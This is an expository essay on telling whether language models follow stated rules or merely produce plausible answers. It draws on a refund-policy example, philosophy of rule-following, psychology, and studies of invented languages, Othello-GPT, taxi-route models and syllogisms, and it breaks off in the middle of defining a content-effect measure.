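# How to tell whether a language model follows a rule or follows what is plausible

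## What it means to follow a rule, and how a test can show it

A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. People who use one usually give it rules in ordinary language. For example, a shop that uses a model to answer customers might tell it to approve refunds only within 30 days of purchase. Suppose the owner reads a week of conversations and sees that the model gave a refund for an unopened kettle bought twelve days earlier, but refused one for a worn pair of boots bought last winter. All the model's answers that week are correct, so the owner concludes that it follows the rule.

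The model may have followed the instruction, but it could have given the same answers if the instruction had no effect. The text that models learn from contains many return policies and conversations between shops and customers, in which a recent purchase still in its box is usually refunded and old boots are not. A model that produced the likely ending each time would have answered every request that week correctly. Separating the two explanations requires a more unusual request. For example, a polite customer might ask on day 34 to return an unopened present because the friend it was meant for has died. Real shops often make an exception in such cases, and people write about it when they do, so approval is a likely continuation even though the instruction requires a refusal.

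Here, a model follows a rule when it complies because it represents the rule and its answer depends on that representation. It follows plausibility when it gives the answer that is likely or familiar given its training data, which often happens to satisfy the rule. The kettle and the boots are agreement cases, in which the plausible answer also satisfies the rule, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model followed. The late present is a conflict case, in which the plausible answer breaks the rule.

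The difference matters to the owner in practice because nobody can test every possible request. A model that follows the rule should keep answering correctly when customers tell unfamiliar stories or the shop cuts the limit to 14 days, while one that follows plausibility will be correct only as long as the requests resemble those where policy matches custom.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) distinguish plausibility that comes from surface regularities, such as which words tend to occur together, from plausibility that comes from the meaning of an instruction. They grant that if patterns at every level of abstraction count, then everything a model does is pattern matching, including following a rule. The remaining question is which patterns an answer depends on, and a plausible answer alone does not show this.

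### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished rules that fit behavior from rules that guide it. For Quine, a rule fits behavior that it correctly describes and guides behavior that it causes. He imagined two grammars of English, one in the old Latin style and one streamlined, that define exactly the same infinite set of correct sentences. Boys in one Danish school learn English from the first grammar and boys in another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, though they guide none of them.

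Quine held that a rule guides a speaker only if the speaker knows the rule and can state it. Noam Chomsky and his followers held that speakers can also have a rule implicitly in mind. Quine replied that such a claim needs evidence. If two sets of rules approve the same sentences, the evidence that speakers follow one set rather than the other has to come from something other than which sentences they accept. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered this objection, but argues that he did not. Quine's demand for evidence seems plainly right for language models. But his condition that the speaker can state the rule is too easy for a model to meet, because the refund rule is in the model's instructions and the model can repeat it on request whether or not it affects any decision.

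*Understanding "Rules"* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving as it requires. A driver who stops at a red light because of the traffic regulations is following the rule, while one who has never heard of them and stops to look at the pretty colour is only behaving as it requires. On this account, an agent follows a rule when a statement of the rule, held somewhere inside the agent, helps cause the behaviour. The agent need not be conscious of this statement. Researchers can use any evidence to test whether it has this causal role, including how the agent learns and what the agent finds hard.

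There is a deeper difficulty, which Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out with Kripke's own example. Someone who has never added numbers of 57 or more works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant another operation, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

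On that reading the correct answer is 5. The suggestion is absurd, yet every sum the person has ever done fits it. The person's disposition to give sums doesn't rule it out, because nobody has dispositions about numbers too large to handle, and the sceptic can move the break beyond that point. Having learned a general instruction doesn't rule it out either, because the instruction is also open to deviant readings. The refund rule has similar alternatives, such as a rule that applies the 30-day limit to items under £2,000 and refunds everything more expensive. If no customer in the records bought anything that expensive, the records fit both rules. A test with a £3,000 sofa rules out this alternative but leaves infinitely many others.

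In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models. The training text is the past use, and a good score on any finite set of new examples only adds more finite use. They recommend looking at how performance changes as a task moves further from the training data while the rule stays the same. A model that has the rule of addition should manage longer numbers, or get worse gradually as it reaches the limits of its memory and precision. In their addition experiment, the models were almost perfect up to the lengths they had met in training, but their performance collapsed beyond them. They also examined six remedies from earlier research. Many of these extended the range, some considerably, but they did not remove the collapse. This is fair evidence that the models do not have the rule, since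 addition does not change with the number of digits. It is not conclusive, because success on long numbers also depends on how a model encodes the position of each digit, so a model might fail for reasons that have little to do with addition itself.

No test, then, can prove that a model has a given rule. The same is true of a human clerk, and Hahn and Chater set Kripke's problem aside because it threatens all of cognitive science and is not a special problem for comparing two explanations. But a test can rule out a particular rival explanation. A good rival to test is that the model follows what is plausible, because this explanation makes definite predictions about the late present and similar cases.

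*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes from Wittgenstein and Kripke the view that following a rule means taking part in a shared practice, in which participants can justify what they do and others can correct them. On this view, a machine that continues a number series correctly is only producing outputs that conform to the rule, and no refund model follows rules, whatever it answers. Under this definition, the owner can still ask whether the model's answer depends on the instruction. Barman and colleagues make the related point that a community's practice settles which answer counts as correct but doesn't show what capacity produced it.

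### Criteria from psychology

Psychologists met the problem in experiments on people. Someone who sees an unfamiliar animal and decides that it is a dog may have applied a rule (it barks and has fur, so it is a dog), or may have judged it by its resemblance to dogs they had seen before. Hahn and Chater (1998) argue in *Similarity and rules* that the difference lies in how the mind matches the new item with stored knowledge. A rule applies only if its condition is fully met. It is also more abstract than the item, since it mentions barking and fur but leaves out size and colour. A judgement of similarity compares the new animal with remembered ones in equal detail, and the match can be partial.

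In 1992 Edward Smith, Christopher Langston and Richard Nisbett proposed criteria for deciding when people use rules, and Hahn and Chater examined several of these along with others from the literature. One criterion is that people should do as well on new items as on familiar ones, since a rule contains no record of what its user has already seen. Another is that using a rule once should speed up its next use, even on quite different material, an effect called priming. Hahn and Chater object that remembered cases may also be stored in an abstract form, and would then produce priming too. A third criterion, that tasks with more rules should be harder, depends entirely on which rules the researcher assumes. People can also report the rule they are using, but in some experiments they reported rules they had not followed.

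Extrapolation is a better test. In one kind of experiment, people learn to press a button for longer when they see a larger shape, and are then shown a shape larger than any they have seen before. If they press for longer than they ever have, they cannot be copying their response to the nearest remembered case. Hahn and Chater count this as strong evidence that people are not relying on similarity to remembered cases, but say it does not establish that they are following a rule, because a tiny neural network with one input and one output would do the same.

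They conclude that no single criterion decides the matter, though several together may be persuasive. They also conclude that refuting one account gives only limited support to the other, because there are other possible explanations. This second point is easy to forget with language models, where an answer that plausibility cannot explain does not show that the model used the rule the experimenter had in mind.

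They concluded that ordinary neural networks neither apply rules nor compute similarity, because such networks contain no stored statement for a new item to match. That conclusion needs adjusting for a model with the refund policy in its instructions, since its input includes the rule in plain English. Whether the model uses that statement to reach its answers remains open. The original doubt still applies to rules that a model learns in training without ever reading them, and probably only examining the model's internals will settle it.

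Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, warns against a proposal that defined a rule by a consequence of using rules. Defining rule-following as giving correct answers in conflict cases would be the same mistake, because those answers are only evidence that a model follows a rule.

### A thousand refund requests

Suppose the shop tests its model on 1,000 requests, of which 950 are agreement cases and 50 are conflict cases. A model that follows only plausibility gets all 950 agreement cases right and all 50 conflict cases wrong, so it scores 95%. Here is how it compares with two other invented models.

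| Model | Agreement cases correct | Conflict cases correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows plausibility only | 950 of 950 (100%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 95.0% |
| Follows the rule, but gets the dates wrong in 6% of requests | 893 of 950 (94%) | 47 of 50 (94%) | 94.0% |
| Follows the rule in half of the conflict cases | 950 of 950 (100%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 97.5% |

The model that consistently applies the rule has the lowest overall score, below even the model that ignores the policy. An owner who relied on that score would notice the mistake only when the mix of requests changed. If conflict cases rose from 5% to 20% of the total, the plausibility-follower would fall to 80% and the rule-follower would stay at 94%. The gap between the two columns is therefore what matters. Researchers who study believable and unbelievable conclusions measure such a gap and call it the content effect.

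With only two possible answers, a model that guessed at random would also get about half the conflict cases right. The 50% in the last row can be distinguished from guessing only because the same model makes no errors in the agreement cases. The sample of 50 is also small. A model with a true rate of 50% would get between about 18 and 32 correct in most runs of the test, which is too wide a range for ranking models that are close together.

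### The tests, and what can mislead in them

The basic test is a conflict case, in which the rule and the plausible answer differ. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of models that sort cases into categories, includes a test of this kind. A model reads a short note about a patient, such as one who wants advice on minor sunburn, and has to classify the case as urgent or not. The instructions add a medically meaningless rule that any case whose note contains the word "saffron" must be classified as urgent. Since nothing in medicine makes saffron an emergency, a model that complies must be responding to the instruction. Models with at least 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) complied in 85 to 96% of cases overall.

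The same experiment shows why correct answers on ordinary notes aren't enough to identify the rule a model follows. Some notes contained a word that only resembled the trigger. Models answered correctly 91 to 100% of the time when that word was a decoy or near-synonym, but only 28 to 31% of the time when the trigger was "velvet" and the note contained a longer word such as "velvetwood". The models had evidently taken in something from the instruction, but they seem to have applied a rule closer to "if these letters occur" than "if this word occurs". The two rules give identical results on ordinary notes. This is Kripke's point, and an experimenter can partly address it by adding near misses for each misreading they can think of.

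Conflict cases can also mislead because the person who judges what is plausible may be wrong. If the training text contains many stories of shops that refuse bereaved customers, then the late present is actually an agreement case. Conflict cases also tend to be unusual in other ways, such as having longer stories or rarer words, and a model may get them wrong for that reason. Once researchers publish a set of conflict cases, later models may learn the answers in training.

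A tester can avoid most of the guesswork with a rule swap, which keeps the request fixed and changes the stated rule, say from a 30-day refund limit to a 14-day one. The model should now refuse a day-20 request that it granted before. The customer's story is the same, so it cannot explain the change in the answer. The tester also needs requests whose answer should stay the same, such as one made on day 5, since a model might become stricter whenever its instructions sound stricter. An unusual limit such as 17 days also helps, because 14 days is a familiar limit with its own examples in the training text.

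Unlike a rule swap, a rewording test changes the words of the rule but keeps its meaning, so the answers should stay the same. Zimmerman and colleagues wrote three versions of nearly every rule in their experiments and assigned them at random across 50 runs for each model, because small changes of wording can alter what a model does. Stable answers alone prove little, since a model that ignores the rule also gives them. A rewording test is therefore informative about a model that has already passed a rule swap. The paraphrase must also be exact. For example, "within 30 days" and "within a month" can set different deadlines in February.

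It can help to compare the model with one that lacks the relevant knowledge. If a model is told to disregard recent events, the natural comparison is an older model whose training stopped before they happened, since its answers show how a model responds with nothing to disregard. For the refund rule, the simplest comparison is to delete the rule and run the same model again. If it still refuses a refund on day 40, the rule was not needed for that refusal, and the request should not be counted as evidence that the model follows the rule. Two separately built models also differ in many other ways, such as size and general skill, and any of these may account for a difference in their answers.

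A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to see whether they carry some piece of information, such as whether the 30 days have passed. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, and a powerful enough probe may work out the answer itself from the raw dates. Steering tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher adds a vector that stands for "the deadline has passed" to the activations and checks whether approvals turn into refusals. If they do, the answer depends on something in that direction, which is the causal role that Hahn and Chater asked for. But the vector may also represent something else, such as suspicion of customers, that would produce refusals too, so the researcher must check that requests without any deadline are unaffected.

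It is easier to ask the model why it refused, or to read its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its answer), but that text is unreliable evidence of what determined the answer. Quine mocked the equivalent method in linguistics, asking native speakers which grammar they really used.

### Three reasons for failing a conflict case

Suppose the model approves the refund for the present on day 34. It may not represent the rule, because it lost track of the instruction in a long prompt or never connected it with this sort of request. It may represent the rule but give the likely answer instead. Or it may apply the rule but get a fact or a step wrong. For example, the customer bought the present on 28 January and wrote on 3 March, but the model counted 28 days.

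These failures look identical in a table of results, but each should produce a different pattern of errors. A model without the rule will fail wherever custom and policy diverge. If plausibility overrides the rule, failures should cluster in the requests that make the wrong answer most plausible, and a duller story with the same dates should get the right answer. Calculation errors should also appear in agreement cases and go in both directions, with some customers refused on day 27. The tester can check for a miscount by putting the number of days into the request. If the model then refuses, it had the rule but miscounted the days. If it still approves, a rule swap or a probe can help show whether the rule is missing or overridden.

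So a low score in conflict cases does not by itself show that a model lacks the rule. Zimmerman and colleagues rely on this when they accept imperfect performance from their models and ask whether the answers move in the direction expected from the instruction. Such a shift shows that the instruction has some influence, but a shop owner would want to know much more before letting the model handle money. Some failures are also hard to classify. The "velvetwood" errors could be slips in applying the intended rule or faithful applications of a slightly different one, and we can't tell which from the published rates.

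### When both contribute

Resemblance can influence people even when they have a rule that always works. *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* uses a method that Lee Brooks and colleagues devised, in which people classify items with such a rule. Some of the test items closely resemble an earlier item from the opposite category, much as a bat resembles a bird. The rule works equally well for these items, so if people do worse on them, the resemblance must have had an effect despite the rule. Hahn and Chater note that several experiments of this type found effects of both rules and similarity, and they compare the mixture to the law, where courts reason from statutes and from precedents.

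Tenenbaum argues in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* that rules and similarity are special cases of a single process of Bayesian learning, which looks more like rule use in some situations and more like similarity in others. On this view, the distinction may still be useful for describing the procedures that approximate that process. A graded response doesn't prove that rules are absent. Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) point to systems for reasoning about probability that weigh many soft constraints against each other while explicitly following the rules of probability.

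A test of a language model should therefore often report the degree to which the model follows the rule, and describe the cases behind that result. For example, two models might each refuse 70% of late refund requests. One refuses nearly every customer who gives no reason but grants nearly every request that comes with a sad story. The other refuses about 70% of requests whatever the story. If a newspaper prints advice on how to word a refund request, the owner should expect the first model to do badly the following week and the second to do about as well as before.

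## Rules the experimenter fully knows: invented languages, Othello and a street map

Anyone who tests the refund model has to guess which answers are plausible, and may have to argue about what the policy requires. There is much less to guess when the experimenter has the full definition of the rules, as with the legal moves in a board game, the turns a street map allows, or the correct sentences of a newly invented language. A program can then work out the right answer to any case, including cases that could never come up in ordinary use.

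The oldest version of the problem concerns grammar. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless, while the same words in reverse order are ungrammatical. He argued that any statistical model would have to rule out both strings equally, because neither had ever occurred in English. The computer scientist Fernando Pereira showed in 2000 that this was wrong. He trained a small statistical model on newspaper text, and it gave the grammatical string about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one. But Chomsky was right that a sentence can be grammatical and very improbable, so a model that favors probable strings has not necessarily learned the grammar.

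### Grammar in sentences that make no sense

Researchers usually test a model's grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", and check which one the model assigns a higher probability. Most of these pairs are agreement cases, because ungrammatical sentences are also rare in the training text. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, instead examined the internal activations of 25 models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen3 families, with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters.

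Their probe subtracts the average activations for a set of ungrammatical sentences from the average for a set of grammatical ones, which gives a vector θ. It classifies a new sentence with activations x as grammatical if θ·x is above zero. A probe this simple has little capacity to learn the grammar by itself.

The conflict cases were sentences whose verbs had nonsensical subjects or objects, like "The idea eats the sofa" and "The idea eat the sofa". A probe that detected oddness would reject both. Li and Kim trained probes only on plausible sentences and tested them on the implausible ones. Accuracy fell by 1.06 percentage points on average, and by 4.34 points for the worst-affected model.

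They also fitted the probe to grammatical examples from the least probable fifth of the sentences and ungrammatical examples from the most probable fifth, so a probe that tracked probability would have learned to classify improbable sentences as grammatical. Accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model. Both results are good evidence that the activations contain information about grammar that is separate from how likely or sensible a sentence is.

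The signal is weak, though. In the five models with the strongest results, the successful English probes were right only 66.6% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. A loss of one point is small compared with a lead of 16 or 17, but it would be negligible compared with a lead of 45. The probes also don't fully separate grammar from other properties, since about 11% of them had some success at telling apart sentences that differed in plausibility, truth or similar qualities. Li and Kim did not test whether the models use this information when they choose words. They avoided chatbots partly because such models may have had explicit instruction about grammar, but they could not rule out that ordinary training text included linguistics papers with lists of labelled examples.

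### Languages that nobody had written in

A drawback of testing models on English is that they read millions of examples of its grammar in training. Zimmerman and colleagues instead invented languages and described them in the prompt, without examples of the output they wanted. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a Llama 3 model with no training in following instructions, and Qwen3, which they ran with and without a chain of thought. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones now exist.

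The simplest language builds its words from a list of letter pairs that hardly ever occur in English, such as VF, PX and ZD. A model might produce these pairs just because it has read them in the prompt, so the experiment used three prompts. The first asked for a 20-sentence story in English. The second listed the pairs and described the language, but still asked for a story in English. The third listed the pairs and asked for a story in the invented language. Here is the median share of listed pairs among all letter pairs in the stories, excluding any text around the stories.

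| Model | English story, no list | English story after the list | Story in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 with chain of thought | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Reading the list had a small effect, while the instruction to use it had a very large one. This is close to a rule swap, although the prompts also differ slightly in other wording. The exception was Llama, whose median was only 0.04% when told to write in the language, which is not reliably different from its result after just reading the list. The measure is also coarse, because a page of the listed pairs in random order would score at least as well as a story. The table therefore shows that the instruction changed the output, but not that anyone could read the result as a language.

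Another language is English with an extra, irrelevant verb in every clause, marked with the ending -qw. One version of the prompt says only that the verb is irrelevant, while the other adds that it should feel random and be unrelated in meaning to the real verb. This added instruction goes against a strong pattern in English, where verbs that are close together usually have related meanings. In all five set-ups, the paired verbs were less similar in meaning when the prompt included the instruction. The number of correctly marked verbs per story also fell, so the models seem to have followed one requirement better and another worse.

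The translation tasks are the most informative because they have an answer key. In one of them, a model translates two short sentences between two invented languages that use the same verb endings with different meanings:

| Ending | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| -qw | past | future |
| -jx | present | past |
| -kz | future | present |

The sentences mean that Mary spoke to her mother and that her mother smiled. "Smiled" is "qtoqw" in language A and "qtojx" in language B. If a model copies the verb from language A, its translation means that the mother will smile. Language B also reorders the sentence and expresses family relations in terms of time, so "Mary's mother" becomes "she-before-Mary".

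The hardest task replaces words with digits. Zero is the space between words, 3 is a pronoun, 5 makes a word female and also marks the past tense, 4 and 6 mark possession, 7 means "father", 8 means "cat" and 9 is the verb "to be". An exclamation mark attached to the verb means a happy feeling. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes 354075608095!, made up of 354 (her), 756 (mother's), 8 (cat) and 95! (was happy), with zeros between them and a dash to end the sentence. Nothing in ordinary text would lead a model to write this string.

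The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many short runs of characters it shared with the correct answer. On the digit task, Qwen3 with a chain of thought had a median of 0.65. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. On the task with verb endings, every model did better than random strings, but a model that copied the question would too, because the correct answer contains Mary's name and the same verb roots as the question. The exact matches that Qwen3 sometimes produced are much stronger evidence of rule-following.

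Without its chain of thought, Qwen3 scored no higher than GPT-4o on the digit task. The network and instructions were the same as when it used a chain of thought, so its failure probably doesn't mean that it had no representation of the rule. The task combines about 17 conditions, and a model that must answer immediately can't work through them one at a time.

To check whether the models could have seen these languages before, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text, the biggest with 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), for distinctive phrases from their prompts and answers. The only match was to a paraphrase of the rule about zero, in documents about embroidery files and email links. They also used the collections to predict the next token after the translation prompts. Only one of 12 variations produced any part of the right answer as the most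 likely continuation. The training data of GPT-4o and Qwen3 is not public, so these checks can't rule out that those two models had seen the languages. In early trials, ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of a rule weeks later, though the researchers thought it very unlikely that this had affected their results.

So at least one model, given only a description, can produce correct strings that are improbable as text. Its outputs don't show how it does this, and the best evidence on that question comes from much smaller models that have learned a single game.

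### A board inside the model

In Othello, two players take turns to place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps an unbroken line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. They gave the model, Othello-GPT, each game only as a list of squares such as D6, with no board, colours or rules. In games that weren't in its training data, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it wasn't relying on memorised games, they trained another copy without any of the games that open with C5, a quarter of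 all possible games, and its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

We can't tell from these high scores whether the model follows the rules or follows what is plausible. In random games, every legal move is equally likely and no illegal move ever occurs, so the likely moves are exactly the legal ones at every position in every test game. We also don't know from the scores how the model arrives at the likely moves, including whether it keeps track of the board to do so.

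Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong on more than 20% of squares. A probe with one extra layer of processing was wrong on 1.7%. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a probe this powerful may have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the activations. The original experiment partly addresses this concern, because the same type of probe was wrong on about a quarter of squares when Li and colleagues applied it to an untrained network, whose activations also preserve some information about the moves.

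*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gave a better answer. It found that the earlier linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property, a disc's colour. A linear probe trained to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent was right on 99.6% of squares in the best layer, against about 75% for black and white. This is because the model predicts moves for both players, and legality depends on whose disc it is, not its colour. A disc that counts as "mine" on one turn counts as "yours" on the next, so to recover the colour a probe would have to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do because it only computes a weighted sum.

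A probe still shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Othello-GPT to a crow that calls out legal moves from outside a window and has arranged two kinds of seeds on its perch to match the current game. The arrangement suggests that the crow uses the seeds, but to be sure, one would have to swap a seed and see whether the next call changes.

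Editing the activations does the same for the model. Suppose it is Black's turn and a white disc stands between an empty square and a black disc, so Black may play on the empty square. If the experimenter changes that white disc to black inside the model but leaves the move history as it was, Black has nothing to trap along that line. The move should then disappear from the predictions, unless another line makes it legal. This creates the conflict case that the game itself could not produce, because the legal moves on the edited board differ from those implied by the move history.

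For each of 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output matched the edited board. If that board had nine legal moves, for example, they took the model's top nine predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. Judged against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move in the list also displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means 0.12 errors is roughly one wrong move in every 17 positions. On another 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler edit. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the activations, which reduced the average from 2.72 to 0.10.

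The unreachable boards matter most because no game in the training data could have contained them. The model's predictions for these boards are therefore hard to explain as only matching the current list of moves to similar lists. The predictions depend on an internal representation of the board, and they change as the rules of Othello require.

Unlike a rule swap, these edits changed the facts and kept the rule the same, as if someone had altered the purchase date in the refund model's memory. They show that the answer depends on a representation of the board, but they don't show what form the rule about trapping discs takes in the network, or whether it has a single form.

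### One rule or a thousand small ones

An eight-layer network can't track the Othello board by replaying a game move by move. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take about one layer per move, and a game can have 60 moves, so the model must use some shortcut. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe could read the board even from a model with one layer, which has less room to process the moves in order.

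Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the model doesn't always use the board position to find legal moves. If it did, the correct position should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the order was often reversed, and this became more common as the game went on. The reversal remained when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the moves legal. Late in the game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough, such as whether an empty square is surrounded by the opponent's discs. Yet editing the model's representation of the board also worked in the second half of the game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model appears to have more than one way to find legal moves.

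In 2024 Lin and colleagues went further in an online article, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*. They argued that the network has no general procedure for Othello, only many independent local rules. One such rule might mark a particular disc as flipped when a certain square has just been played and certain neighbours are occupied. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for such rules in single neurons, but keeps the broader account in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict moves. The two descriptions are compatible, since the local rules would be how the model does both.

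In Othello, following a bag of heuristics can amount to following the rule, because the rule can be written out in full as a list of patterns. A move is legal if, in at least one direction, the empty square is followed by one or more of the opponent's discs and then by one of the player's own. Counting every starting square, direction and length, there are 960 such lines on the board, excluding those that start from the four central squares, which are never empty. A network with a detector for each line would get every legal move right on every possible board, provided that it represented the board correctly. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters, which is ample space for these detectors.

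A list can have gaps. Someone who understands trapping will recognise a line of six discs along the edge even if they have never seen one, whereas a list that lacks this entry fails only on that line. Long lines along the edge are uncommon, so the failure would hardly change the average score. The average error rates, before or after editing, therefore don't rule out a few such gaps, and a tester who wanted to find them would have to check the 960 lines one by one.

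### A city with impossible streets

Othello-GPT's valid moves mostly agree with its internal board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found a model that gave valid directions despite having a badly distorted internal map of the streets. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers on Manhattan routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points. The training data didn't include the map, just as Othello-GPT's didn't include the board. Each route was given as a starting intersection and a destination, followed by a series of directions such as "north" or "southeast".

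The models did very well by the usual standard. The streets allowed nearly every turn they proposed, and they usually found a valid route to the destination. A probe could also read the current intersection from their activations most of the time. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the models had learned the map.

The researchers then tested for consistency, using an idea from the theory of formal languages. If two routes with the same destination have reached the same intersection, the same onward routes must be valid after both. If they have reached different intersections, some onward routes should be valid after one but not the other. The taxi models often failed these comparisons, in particular by accepting an onward route after one route and rejecting it after another that ended in the same place. Testing single turns can't detect this, because many intersections allow the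 same next turn and differ only several blocks later.

To make the errors visible, the researchers reconstructed the map that a model's directions implied. They collected many routes from the model and placed the real intersections at their real positions. Then they followed each route turn by turn and drew the streets it required. Where the model gave a direction in which no real street leads, they added a street that left the intersection in that direction and ended at another one nearby. They limited how long a street could be and how many could meet at one point. The resulting map had streets at impossible angles and streets that passed over others like bridges.

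A few random errors might also produce a strange map. To test this, the researchers added random errors to correct routes from the real map and put them through the same procedure. The resulting map was much closer to the real city, so the model's errors were not just noise. Still, the map reconstructed from the model's outputs is only one that would explain them. Nobody found it inside the network, and the model may have no map of any kind.

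This had a practical consequence when the researchers forced detours by replacing the turn a model chose with another legal one, as a closed road might. When they did this at about 1% of turns, one model's share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. If a route has around 40 turns, about two thirds of routes will have no detour, so this drop would mean that the model failed on most of the routes that did have one.

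A model trained on random walks through the city handled detours much better than one trained on shortest routes, though the map it implied was still incoherent. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello when they applied their consistency tests to two versions of Othello-GPT. Only the version trained on random games passed. The other was trained on championship games, and Li and colleagues had found that its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. One explanation is that expert players and efficient drivers avoid most of the moves and turns the rules allow, so the training data contains few examples of them. The amount of data may also matter. Li and colleagues had nearly 180 times as many random games as championship games for training, and there were also many more random walks than shortest routes.

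Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested trained models differently, by giving them a small amount of further training on a new task that depends on the same underlying facts and looking at how they generalised. One transformer predicted the orbits of planets accurately, but when they trained it to predict the forces, its answers fitted a meaningless formula rather than Newton's law, and the formula changed with the sample of solar systems. Othello models tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This is consistent with the probes, which recover nearly every square, but it suggests that when these models learn something new, they rely more on the distinctions that mattered for predicting the next move than on the full position.

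### What a near-perfect score is worth

When the rule is known exactly, a near-perfect rate of valid output is good evidence that the model will also do well on new cases of the same kind. Othello-GPT's score rules out both guessing and repeating memorized games, and anyone who needs legal moves in more random games can rely on the model. The taxi model would also work for a driver who never has to leave the suggested route. How the models get their answers matters little for these uses.

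The same score is poor evidence about cases of another kind, because the taxi model and the Othello model trained on random games look almost equally good until someone interferes. The taxi model breaks down after a legal turn it would not have chosen, while the Othello model keeps giving correct moves even on boards that can't exist. A probe would not have told them apart either, since both passed that test fairly well. The difference showed up when researchers forced a change in the middle of the task and checked whether two histories with the same result led to the same answers.

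Both methods also work for less exact rules. A tester of the refund model can write two very different conversations that establish the same purchase date and kind of item, and check whether the decisions match. The tester can also have a colleague interrupt each conversation halfway through with a corrected date. If the model uses the corrected date in one conversation and ignores it in the other, the tester has found the equivalent of an impossible street, even if every refund that month was correct.

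## Syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions

Formal logic has rules as exact as those of Othello, but they apply to sentences about birds and flowers, and a reader can have an opinion about such sentences before checking any rule. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion that together relate three terms. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true, whatever the terms mean. Its conclusion is plausible, or believable, if it is true in the real world. These examples of the four combinations come from Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*:

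| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers, and robins are birds, so robins have feathers. | All mammals walk, and whales are mammals, so whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen, and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form, so anyone who applies the rules of logic has to judge them alike. The arguments about robins and mice are agreement cases, because checking whether the conclusion is true gives the right answer without any logic. Those about whales and roses are conflict cases.

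In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard found that people often accept invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues published the first large replication in language models in 2024. Later studies have mostly tried to measure the effect more exactly, explain it or remove it.

### The size of the effect

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect in ten models and looked for its cause in their activations. They built 1,280 syllogisms from the 64 possible pairs of premise forms and ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half of the conclusions are true in the real world. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The prompt defined a valid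 argument as one whose conclusion logically follows from its premises. The models had to reply with a single word in one condition and wrote a chain of thought first in the other.

The content effect (CE) compares accuracy across the four cells:

CE = ½ [(accuracy on valid plausible − accuracy on valid implausible) + (accuracy on invalid implausible − accuracy on invalid plausible)]

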